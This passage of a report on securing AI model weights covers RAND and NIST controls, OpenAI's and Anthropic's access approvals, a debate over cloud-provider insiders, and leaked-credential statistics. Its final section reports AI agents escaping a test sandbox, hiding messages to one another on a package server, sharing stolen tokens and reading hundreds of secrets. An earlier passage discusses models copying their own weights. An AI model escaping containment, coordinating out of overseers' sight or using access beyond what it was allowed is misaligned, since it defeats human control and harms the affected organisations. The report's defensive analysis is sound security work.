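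SL4 limits every connection out of the protected system, including the one that serves customers. At the suggested 5 per cent a year, the example model could send out 100 GB annually, or about 46,000 answers a day if a thousand-word answer takes 6 KB. A popular service would need many separate systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own output limit. The experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

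The limit does not slow a restart if the training machines and their storage are inside the same protected system, because the 14 TB never cross its boundary. Sending one checkpoint to a backup site would use 140 years of the allowance, so it would have to go through the separate approval process for copies.

### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for protecting weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. The researchers designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. Both this period and the security levels themselves are planning estimates. The 2024 report calls for an SL3 security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company, whichever is larger.

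RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalogue that American government agencies use for their own systems. Each control has a number, which lets an auditor check it separately. The originals that matter most for reading checkpoints are these:

| NIST control | Subject | What an organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2(2) | Temporary and emergency accounts | Removes or disables them automatically after a set time |
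| AC-3(2) | Dual authorisation | Requires two people to approve chosen actions |
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | Divides sensitive tasks among people and sets their permissions to match |
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Gives users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks need |
| IA-5 | Credential management | Replaces credentials after a set time or after certain events |
| IA-5(7) | Embedded credentials | Keeps unencrypted fixed credentials out of applications and stored files |
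| IA-9 | Service identity | Identifies and authenticates each service before it communicates |
| AU-3 | Content of audit records | Logs what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result and who was involved |
| AU-9 | Protection of audit records | Prevents unauthorised people from reading, changing or deleting logs |
| SC-28 | Stored information | Protects stored data against disclosure or alteration |

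IA-5(7) covers the problem of keys in job configurations almost exactly. If run 42's job description contained an unencrypted storage key, the run would violate this control no matter who could read the description.

Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. IA-5, for example, requires a replacement period for credentials, but NIST doesn't set its length. One company could choose an hour and another a year, and both could report that they apply the control. A list adapted for AI companies improves on the catalogue mainly if it fills in these blanks or at least gives a method for choosing the values.

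*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to protect unreleased weights with NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, the high-impact baseline of the 800-53 catalogue or a comparable standard. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls, and the high-impact one is NIST's strictest. This baseline includes least privilege and separation of duties but omits AC-3(2), IA-5(7) and IA-9. A company could therefore apply all of it and still let one person approve a read of the weights and leave keys in its job configurations.

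NIST also plans to make its own selections from the same catalogue for several uses of AI, in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. Each overlay adds, removes or tightens controls for a particular setting. NIST names model weights among the components to protect.

### The highest level

In 2024, RAND concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5, partly because the necessary hardware did not exist. It called for secure devices that would hold the weights and run the model but have no function for releasing them. Such devices already protect encryption keys, which are small, but a frontier model would need many of them working together at high speed.

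*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a detailed standard for SL5. It is an overlay of the NIST catalogue with 43 controls, and its target date is 2028 or 2029. RAND lists 262 controls for SL3, but the smaller number does not make SL5 easier to meet. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead. Adding shielded rooms to a finished data centre is much harder than shortening the life of a storage credential, which a company can do in an afternoon.

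RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that companies could build now with proven technology, a more optimistic assessment than the 2024 report's. The facilities use strict separation between parts of the system and connections that can physically carry data in only one direction. The design is for data centres that run finished models, and it does not solve the harder problem of controlling access during a training run, when engineers often change the code and thousands of machines write new checkpoints.

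### Rules for people and rules for jobs

RAND's 2024 security levels cover people in much more detail than the jobs and services that do most of the reading. SL3 limits the number of people with access to the weights but not the number of jobs. A company could allow only 20 people to copy the weights while 2,000 jobs read them all day. If any engineer can change the code those jobs run, every engineer effectively has access to the weights.

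At SL2, a person must use a hardware security key for sensitive actions, either every time or whenever more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last login. An unattended job has nobody to touch the key, so the closest equivalent is a workload identity with a short-lived credential, but the levels do not give a maximum lifetime for that credential. At SL3, employees with access to the weights also go through extensive screening every six months. For programs, the corresponding measures are code review, comparison of the installed software with an approved copy and, at SL4, hardware that runs only signed code.

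Two rules would cover both an employee who has changed teams and an old evaluation job with a working key. At SL2, the security team should know which people, devices, services and processes have access to what, and remove permissions they no longer need. At SL3, no device may hold a credential that its function does not require. Another RAND guide, which lists controls for model weights, is narrower. Its controls MW.ACA-1 and MW.ACA-2 call for encryption and for permissions based on roles and privileges, and both describe the aim as restricting access to authorised personnel.

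Applying the rules for people directly to jobs would cause long delays. RAND counts access to the weights as a sensitive interaction, except access only to run the model, and SL3 requires a security review before any sensitive action. Taken literally, this means a review before every restart of run 42. If each review took one hour, the run's roughly 520 restarts would leave 10,000 machines idle for almost 22 days in total.

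A more practical reading is that the company reviews the job's code and permissions once and then lets it restart without new approval. Later changes to the code would also need review, and training code changes often. RAND partly addresses this by asking companies to keep the code that touches the weights small and simple. If a short, stable program loads the checkpoint and gives the rest of the job only limited functions, two people can check changes to that program while researchers continue to edit everything else. At SL4, changes to that program would also wait at least 24 hours, so that more people have time to notice a malicious one.

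This separation is difficult in training because the experimental code itself adjusts the weights. It works better for evaluation, which mostly needs the model's answers.

### From guidance to legal duties

RAND describes its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company may aim for SL3 or set its own level, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, but this does not by itself give outsiders the right to inspect the result. A separate RAND study examines how governments and industries enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and what the United States could adopt for AI. It identifies four foundations of a successful regime, including leadership.

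The European Union's Code of Practice calls for measures against models that copy themselves. The 2024 analysis hardly considers this threat, since the attackers in its five classes are people and organisations. Its closest attack vector is prompt-triggered code execution, in which a person writes text that causes a model to run harmful code.

A policy against self-copying has to separate the inference server from the tools that the model can use, such as a command line, even though they often run on the same machine. The server must read the weights to run the model, but the tools should have no access to them. If the tools run under the server's identity, the storage system cannot distinguish a normal start-up from a model fetching its own weights. A separate identity for the tools, with an explicit denial for every folder of weights, would let the storage system block the model's request.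 The company would also have to keep the tools from accessing the server's memory and credentials.

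## What AI companies disclose about who can read their weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how an employee gets permission to read model weights. At both companies, someone else must approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. In these accounts, neither company discloses how many employees can request permission, how long it lasts, or how long the credentials used by training jobs remain valid.

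Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and left out some details because a full description of the controls would help an attacker. The accounts are good evidence that a control exists somewhere in the company, but weaker evidence that it covers every copy of the weights.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the supercomputers the company uses to train its models. They run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and use Kubernetes to start jobs. OpenAI treats unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect on these systems.

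A service called AccessManager handles employees' requests for access. A request for weights goes roughly like this:

1. The employee searches for a resource, such as a folder of checkpoints.
2. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, suggests roles that would open it.
3. The employee requests one of these roles.
4. AccessManager passes the request to the approvers that the policy names. Storage that holds weights requires multi-party approval.
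5. The employee gets the role for a set period and loses it at the end unless it is renewed.

The suggestions in step 2 address a common cause of excessive permissions. An employee who needs one checkpoint of run 42 may not know that a role for that run exists, and may request a general storage role that also opens hundreds of other runs. GPT-4 can suggest the narrower role, but it can also suggest the wrong one, so OpenAI relies on the employee, and then any approvers, to notice mistakes. The employee is the weaker check because a role that is too broad doesn't interfere with their work the way one that is too narrow does.

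OpenAI does not specify how many people "multi-party" approval requires. If the employee requesting access counts as one of the parties, two dishonest colleagues could read the weights. If the policy requires two approvers besides the employee, it would take three. It is also unclear whether renewing a role needs fresh approval. If employees can renew their own roles, they could keep their access indefinitely.

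The length of a permission matters as much as its approval. On average, the number of active permissions equals the number approved per day multiplied by their length in days. A company that approves 40 requests a day for 12 hours each has about 20 active at any time. If each lasts a week, it has about 280. RAND's SL3 allows 20 people to have access that lets them copy the weights. Comparing only active permissions with that limit is generous to the company, because it leaves out everyone else who could get one.

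AccessManager's policies can be strict or flexible depending on the resource, so someone has to mark each folder of weights, including new ones, as sensitive. If a job converts a checkpoint to another format and saves it in an ordinary research folder, an employee might get access to the copy through a role that needs only one approval or none.

OpenAI says it uses Kubernetes roles to limit what each job may do, and further rules to restrict the job's privileges and network access when it starts. It also says that jobs can send data outside the research environment only to approved destinations, and that some higher-risk tasks run in gVisor, software that adds a layer of isolation between a program and the machine.

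OpenAI keeps credentials in key management services, and only authorised jobs and people can retrieve them. This is safer than writing a storage key into a job's specification, but a job that fetches a long-lived key from a secure store still holds that key while it runs. OpenAI does not disclose whether its jobs receive long-lived keys or short-lived credentials.

OpenAI also requires multi-party approval for changes to the code that builds and configures its research infrastructure. This rule does not cover the experimental code that researchers write, which may be the code that loads the weights.

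OpenAI also allows exceptions, which it considers vital in some cases because research needs change quickly, and says that other controls should compensate for them. It describes its protections for weights just as loosely, saying they "may include" approval, private network connections, limits on outgoing traffic and detection systems. This description dates from June 2024. OpenAI has since raised the security standards for its research environments, and it described those changes in August 2026.

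### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4, is more specific about what happens when a person asks for weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

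Under the two-party control, any employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Requiring a physical key stops an attacker who has only a stolen password. Requiring a second person to approve access makes the takeover of one employee's account less likely to expose the weights, because the attacker must also deceive or compromise the approver. Neither requirement helps much against malware on the laptop of an employee whose request has just been approved, because the malware can use that employee's access.

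Anthropic does not say who the second party approving access is. A colleague on the same team can judge whether the researcher's reason makes sense but may approve the request out of courtesy. A security officer may be more suspicious but less able to tell whether the researcher needs a particular checkpoint.

The control was part of a longer plan. Anthropic's version history of its safety policy (2026) still lists the measures the company intended to take as of October 2024. These included replacing persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access through the smallest possible set of permissions, and giving researchers convenient tools that do not need direct access to the weights. The 2025 account covers temporary access in some detail but does not mention the tools. They would matter a great deal in practice, because fewer requests for direct access would let approvers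 examine each one more closely.

For jobs, the nearest equivalent of the two-party control is code review, because anyone who can change a job's code can read whatever the job reads. For the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes, and a named team for critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. As with OpenAI, it isn't clear how much of the research code these rules cover.

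Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, a control it calls preliminary and experimental.

Anthropic's next steps include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" and making sure that exceptions end on time. So in May 2025 some people or systems could still get around at least some of the controls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two-party control was one of those controls.

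### Published controls for people and for jobs

The table compares the two accounts. "Not described" means only that the company's account does not cover the point, and the company may well have a control for it.

| Subject | OpenAI: people | OpenAI: jobs | Anthropic: people | Anthropic: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to read weights | Multi-party | Not described | Second party, at the time of the request | Not described |
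| Proof of identity | Azure login, with extra checks when it looks risky | Azure authentication for storage | Physical security key | Not described |
| Expiry of access | After a set period | Not described | After a limited period | Not described |
| Limits on permissions | Specific roles, suggested by a model | Kubernetes roles | Roles with least privilege | Not described separately |
| Stored secrets | Only authorised people can retrieve them | Only authorised jobs can retrieve them | Not described | Not described |
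| Code changes | Multi-party approval for infrastructure code | Automatic checks of infrastructure settings | Extra review of some changes | Signed software builds |
| Outgoing data | Approved destinations only | Approved destinations only | Limited rate | Limited rate |

The gaps are mostly in the columns for jobs, although most reads come from jobs. An outsider could work out from these accounts roughly how a researcher at either company gets permission to read a checkpoint, but not how long a training job's credential lasts, whether it gives access to one run or all of them, or whether an engineer could copy it and use it elsewhere.

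### What Anthropic's 2026 policy kept

The ASL-3 protections began as a requirement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

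Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. The summary of these protections mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming the two-party control, so Anthropic could replace it with something it considers equally strong.

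If Anthropic weakened its process for approving access to weights, it would normally disclose the change in a Risk Report, which it has committed to publish every three to six months. When a Risk Report describes a protection, the company must either keep to the description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. Readers could therefore learn of the change months after Anthropic made it. This is still better than OpenAI's 2024 description, which includes no promise to report changes.

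Anthropic has more ambitious plans for models that could automate AI research. It would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems as well as people. This could cover the jobs that the 2025 account leaves out if the logs include checkpoint reads by those jobs.

For the same models, the policy recommends that every developer prevent even its chief executive and most privileged technical staff from getting around the company's rules on using its models. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

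### Employees outside the ASL-3 standard

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, though a footnote excludes some employees.

The footnote distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their permissions, not their skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to them or can request temporary access. The standard covers only basic insiders.

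Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the ASL-3 protections, and described it as a minor revision. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

Excluded employees still have to go through the two-party control. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against theft by these employees.

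Whether the revision was minor depends on how many people it covers, which Anthropic has not published. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 can request access to the weights and 10 have it on a given day. All 300 fall outside the standard, because the footnote applies to everyone who can request access. Replacing permanent access with access on request makes the weights safer but doesn't reduce that number.

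The phrase "systems that process model weights" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the storage and servers from which a person could copy the files, or it could include any machine on which a researcher runs experiments with a model. Under the broader reading, the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also affects protection against outsiders. Criminal groups are in scope, and they commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee is a sophisticated insider, the criminals get the permissions of someone the standard does not claim to stop. Anthropic can reasonably answer that the two-party control addresses this case, since one stolen account should not be enough. How well the control works depends on how carefully the second party checks requests.

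There is a case for the narrower standard. ASL-3 is mainly about small groups with limited technical skills, and protection against ordinary attackers may be enough to keep the weights from them. Stopping theft by a trusted researcher who needs the weights for work is much harder and could slow research considerably. But a researcher could sell or publish the weights, and the people the standard is meant to stop could then get them.

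### Cloud providers' staff

Anthropic also runs its models in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. It requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access limits, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model.

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post from November of that year, argues that this is not enough to meet the ASL-3 standard. The argument runs as follows:

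1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of Anthropic's cloud providers.
2. Customers can use Claude in many of the providers' regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a provider could give an espionage team physical access to those machines and have someone alter the access records.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.
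5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against a group that the standard covers.

The argument would fail if the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered the providers' staff and executives. Habryka maintains that no fair reading covers them, because an insider is an employee or at most a contractor of Anthropic. Otherwise, he argues, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a competing company and still comply with its policy.

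Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable espionage team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. He objected that Anthropic's practice did not match its written commitment, but he did not call its choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether the protections would hold even if a provider's senior executives supported a theft of the weights. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 exclusion dealt with the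 concern.

The two replies address different questions. Anthropic may have installed every ASL-3 control in its partners' data centres, as Clinton's public reply suggests, but those controls may not stop a provider's executives from reading the weights. The second reply is a defence only if those executives count as insiders.

Another Anthropic employee supported the broader meaning of "insider". He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka estimated that the broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. The employee did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected most of the excluded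 people to work at Anthropic itself.

Later in the exchange, this employee said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not say why the footnote refers to access to systems instead. On his reading, the standard covers a data-centre technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to read the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he had not followed every detail of how it checked its partners' security.

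If the technician is in scope, Anthropic's compliance depends on a technical question, whether the technician could actually extract the weights. One participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no operator can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

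Neither side produced evidence about the machines that run Claude. Habryka inferred their location from the list of regions where customers can use the model, and their weaknesses partly from an Anthropic paper on how to protect weights while a model is running. That the paper recommends a protection does not prove that Anthropic lacks it. Anthropic gave assurances that an outsider could not check. A well-informed critic and an Anthropic employee read the same footnote and disagreed about whom it covers.

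### Numbers and tests that remain private

To judge these controls, an outsider would need to know how many people can request access, how many requests the approvers refuse and how many exceptions are in force. Anthropic publishes one staffing figure, that 5.2 per cent of its employees work in security or "security-adjacent" roles. This is near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range expected under its ASL-3 standard. The figure does not show how many people can read the weights.

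A company with a low exception rate could still have a serious security gap. If it requires two-party approval for 99 of its 100 folders of weights, but the last one holds a full copy of its best model, a thief needs access only to that folder. For the rate to be useful, the company would also have to disclose which weights each exception exposes and how long the exception lasts.

Company disclosures also leave unclear which systems their controls cover. OpenAI's description covers its research environment but may not cover the servers that run ChatGPT. Anthropic's two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to weights, but the company does not list the systems that enforce it. Someone who can log in to a training machine might be able to copy the weights from memory without requesting the checkpoint. The control would apply only if this counts as "access to model weights."

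Both companies have brought in outside testers. OpenAI reports that a leading security consultancy tried to break into its research environment, but does not name the firm or give the results. Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the early design of its ASL-3 controls. Anthropic also holds general security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These require audits, but a company can earn them without showing that its controls would stop a researcher with a stolen credential from copying a checkpoint.

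Monitoring is just as hard to judge from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The case shows that unauthorised use can continue for weeks at a company that describes extensive monitoring. Nobody took any weights, and the case does not show that the controls on weights would fail.

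Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, outside reviewers would receive a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. The company must arrange a full review if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, but the result may stay private. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its protections work.

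An independent reviewer can disagree with a company even when both have seen private material. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the research organisation METR, examined Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not cover the security of the weights.

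## Leaked keys: measurements and incident reports

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether its training jobs carry long-lived keys, so outsiders cannot count them. But researchers and security firms have counted leaked keys in other software for years, and some companies have explained how particular credentials leaked. Most of this evidence concerns keys in general, and few of the leaked keys are known to have given access to model weights.

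### How one key becomes many copies

Suppose run 42 had no workload identity, and an engineer wrote a long-lived storage key into its job configuration instead. The engineer saves the configuration, a text file, with the training code in a version control system. Anyone who can read the code can then read the key. Deleting the key from the file later doesn't remove it, because the system keeps every earlier version.

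The key spreads further when the job runs. A build program packs the code and configuration, including the key, into a container image that all 10,000 machines download. On each machine, the key may become an environment variable, a named setting that the training program and any program it starts can read. An experiment tracker, which records each run's settings and results, may store the key along with the learning rate. If the program crashes, the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory, may also contain the key. An engineer who needs help may paste the configuration into a chat. Then another team copies the configuration file, with the key still in it, as a template for run 43.

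GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives figures for several of these places. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked keys, so it benefits from large numbers, and outsiders cannot check its figures for private systems. It found at least one secret (a key, password or similar credential) in 32.2 per cent of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. GitGuardian thinks people take less care with code that they expect to stay private. Company code may also connect to more databases and paid services than the average public project does.

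Keys also leak outside code. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28 per cent involved only chat, ticket and documentation tools such as Slack and Jira. Another 4 per cent involved both such a tool and code. A company that searches only its code would miss more than a quarter of the incidents.

GitGuardian also scanned code servers and container image stores that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. It found secrets in 18 per cent of the images and 12 per cent of the repositories. Sixty per cent of the cloud credentials in the images still worked, compared with 47 per cent of those in the repositories. An image is closer to the running program than the source code is, so its keys are more likely to be current.

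The best data on leaked secrets in single machines come from an attack by the malware Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through packages that programmers install and collected secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as configuration files, build outputs and tool caches. Build servers, which assemble and test code automatically, made up 59 per cent of the machines.

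Templates can spread the practice of writing keys into files, as well as the keys themselves. Many programs connect language models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the setup guides for some popular MCP tools show users how to write a key directly into the configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and could confirm that 2,117 of them (8.8 per cent) worked at the time.

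GitGuardian's figures for experiment trackers cover leaked keys to the trackers, not keys stored inside them. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, one such tracker, rose by 114 per cent in 2025. Someone with one of these keys might be able to read the configurations the tracker has recorded, including any storage keys in them.

### Counts in public code

For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) looked for leaked keys on GitHub in two ways. They used its search function for almost six months to find newly saved files, and they scanned a snapshot of about 3.4 million public repositories.

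The researchers looked only for 19 types of key with a recognisable format. The identifier of an AWS access key, for example, begins with AKIA. They left out passwords, which have no fixed format. They also discarded matches that contained ordinary words or simple sequences, or whose randomness was unusual for that type of key.

The search found 201,642 different keys in more than 100,000 repositories, including 4,648 AWS key identifiers. The researchers examined a sample of 240 keys, judged from the context whether each owner would have wanted the key kept secret, and estimated that about 89 per cent of all the keys were sensitive. They didn't try to use any of the keys, because doing so could have harmed the owners. The study gives a lower bound on how many keys people publish, but it doesn't show how many of them worked or what they gave access to.

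Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the leaks. The researchers compared the leaking repositories with about 100,000 random ones and found no meaningful difference in how active the projects were or how much their contributors had worked on GitHub. Hiring experienced engineers is probably not enough to keep keys out of an AI company's code.

In the newest count, GitGuardian reports that people added 28,649,024 secrets to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024, which it describes as the largest jump it has recorded. Commits (saved changes) rose by 43 per cent in the same year. On these figures, secrets per thousand commits fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8, so the total rose because people published more code. The total is much larger than the 2019 count, but the two are not comparable because GitGuardian looks for many more types of secret, including passwords.

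GitGuardian found that 3.2 per cent of commits made in 2025 with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked a secret. That was about twice the rate for all public commits, but by December the Claude Code rate had fallen to roughly that of human programmers. For much of the year, these commits were also about twice as long as human ones, so each had more chances to leak a secret. The figures therefore do not show that the agent was more likely to leak a secret per line of code.

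A survey can estimate how many developers have had a leak, which counts of keys don't show. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 109 developers in 2021, and 33 (30.3 per cent) reported one. The sample is small, and 59 of the respondents came from 5,310 GitHub users whom the researchers had invited. Developers who had had a leak may have been more or less willing to answer than others.

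The researchers also interviewed 14 developers who had experienced leaks. One had leaked a secret through the log of an automated workflow. Another described a colleague who pasted code into a public page to get help with it. A third said leaks happened four or five times a year. At one company, people got access to any secret they asked for.

When asked how to prevent leaks, 60 survey respondents mentioned keeping secrets outside the code, such as in an environment variable or a central store. Only six mentioned short-lived or regularly replaced secrets, though the question was open-ended, so some of the others may have used short-lived credentials without mentioning them. Most of the advice was to put the key somewhere safer. An environment variable is only somewhat safer, because it keeps the key out of version control but not out of a crash dump.

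### How long leaked keys keep working

Meli and colleagues checked whether the keys they found stayed online. Owners removed about 6 per cent within an hour and 12 per cent within a day. After 16 days, 81 per cent were still online. No owner who removed a key also erased it from the repository's history, so anyone could still recover it.

A key that stays online may no longer work, because its owner can cancel it at the service without deleting the text. GitGuardian checked for this by retesting secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 per cent in January 2026, so about one in twelve of the surviving keys stopped working during 2025. The test covers only services that GitGuardian can check automatically, and some of the keys probably open nothing of value. The company rates about 10 per cent of working secrets as low-impact.

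GitGuardian suggests that owners leave leaked keys in place because replacing them might break something. The company in run 42 would first have to find every job and tool that uses the key, and any that it missed would stop working. Doing nothing causes no visible trouble until a thief uses the key. Krause and colleagues cite Toyota, which took more than five years to cancel a server credential that someone published in 2017. The credential exposed the accounts of 296,019 customers.

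Attackers can find a key on GitHub soon after it leaks. Meli and colleagues saved a known piece of text to GitHub once a minute for a day and measured how long it took to appear in search results. The median was 20 seconds. A one-hour credential leaked this way would still have most of its hour left when a fast attacker found it, but it would be useless to anyone who found it the next day.

### Microsoft's storage token

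In a 2023 case, a leaked credential gave access to an AI research team's storage. ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a researcher accidentally included a token in a web link while contributing to open-source AI models. The link was meant to share some files, but it also gave access to another 38 TB of private files.

The token was a shared access signature, a type of credential for Microsoft's Azure storage. Wiz, the security company that found the leak, writes in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that whoever creates such a token chooses its permissions, scope and expiry. The token can cover a single file or the whole storage account, and it can last forever. The account still looks private to anyone who inspects it, because the permission is in the link.

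This token gave full control of the whole account. The Stack reports that the private files it exposed included passwords, keys for other Microsoft storage accounts and credentials for services such as Slack. The token also allowed changes to files, and ThreatDown's *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed terabytes of sensitive data* quotes Wiz's warning that an attacker could have put malicious code into the AI models in the account, which other people would then have downloaded.

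The timeline in Security Affairs shows that the token originally had an expiry date:

- 20 July 2020: the token appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021.
- 6 October 2021: the expiry date changes to 6 October 2051.
- 22 June 2023: Wiz finds the token and reports it to Microsoft.

Microsoft revoked the token two days after the report, by which time it had been public for 1,069 days. The original expiry date would have ended the exposure after 442 days, but the day after the token expired, it was extended by 30 years. An expiry date gives little protection if the person it inconveniences can change it. In the design for run 42, the token service sets the one-hour limit and a researcher cannot extend it.

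Microsoft said that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Both statements could be true even if an outsider copied the 38 TB during those three years.

Other incident reports have the same weakness, because they cover only leaks that somebody noticed and made public. A thief who copies a file and never uses it in public may not appear in any report. Harmless leaks are missing too, since a company that replaces a leaked key the same afternoon has little reason to announce it. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of leaked keys leads to a theft. Contacting the affected organisations may not bring much information either. When GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to website certificates and sent more than 4,000 alerts to 600 organisations, fewer than 10 per cent of the organisations replied.

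### Credentials in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The agents used several kinds of credential, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives unusual detail about which ones worked.

Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential to fetch software from an internal package server. From May, agents also used it to leave messages for one another on the server. They did not need to exploit a security flaw, because the credential already let them write files. OpenAI removed it from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the server and caused an outage. If each job had been given its own identity and read-only access to packages, the server could have rejected the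 messages and logged which jobs tried to leave them.

Agents also found other people's credentials on the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. Like the keys in GitGuardian's retest, these tokens had leaked and nobody had revoked them.

Inside Hugging Face, the agents collected more credentials, some of them from a server's environment variables. Temporary credentials also worked for them. One set let an agent read information about a single machine and the pod on it, but the system denied its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. The agent used these credentials before they expired, so their narrow scope, not their expiry, limited what it could do. Another credential, taken from a server of the same kind, let an agent read a stored secret that led to access equivalent to an administrator's.

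On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a central store in OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI had described stores of this kind as a protection in 2024, but if one identity can read the whole store, anyone who steals its credentials can take every secret at once.

The agents obtained their first production credentials from Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and connected the intrusion with its own agents the next day. By then, Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials.

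OpenAI reports that the incident had no effect on customer data or its products, but does not say whether the agents read any model weights. By 23 July it had shut down the jobs that used one family of internal research models involved in the incident and locked down the family's weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use and which it had found only after the first lockdown. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the files' encryption keys.

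OpenAI may only have wanted to stop anyone from running these models again, so none of this proves that it suspected a theft of weights. But the late discovery on 29 July is relevant to any company that keeps many checkpoints, because OpenAI was searching its own systems for copies of one model family during an emergency and still needed almost another week to find one of them. Rekeying also cannot protect a copy that someone has already taken together with the old key.

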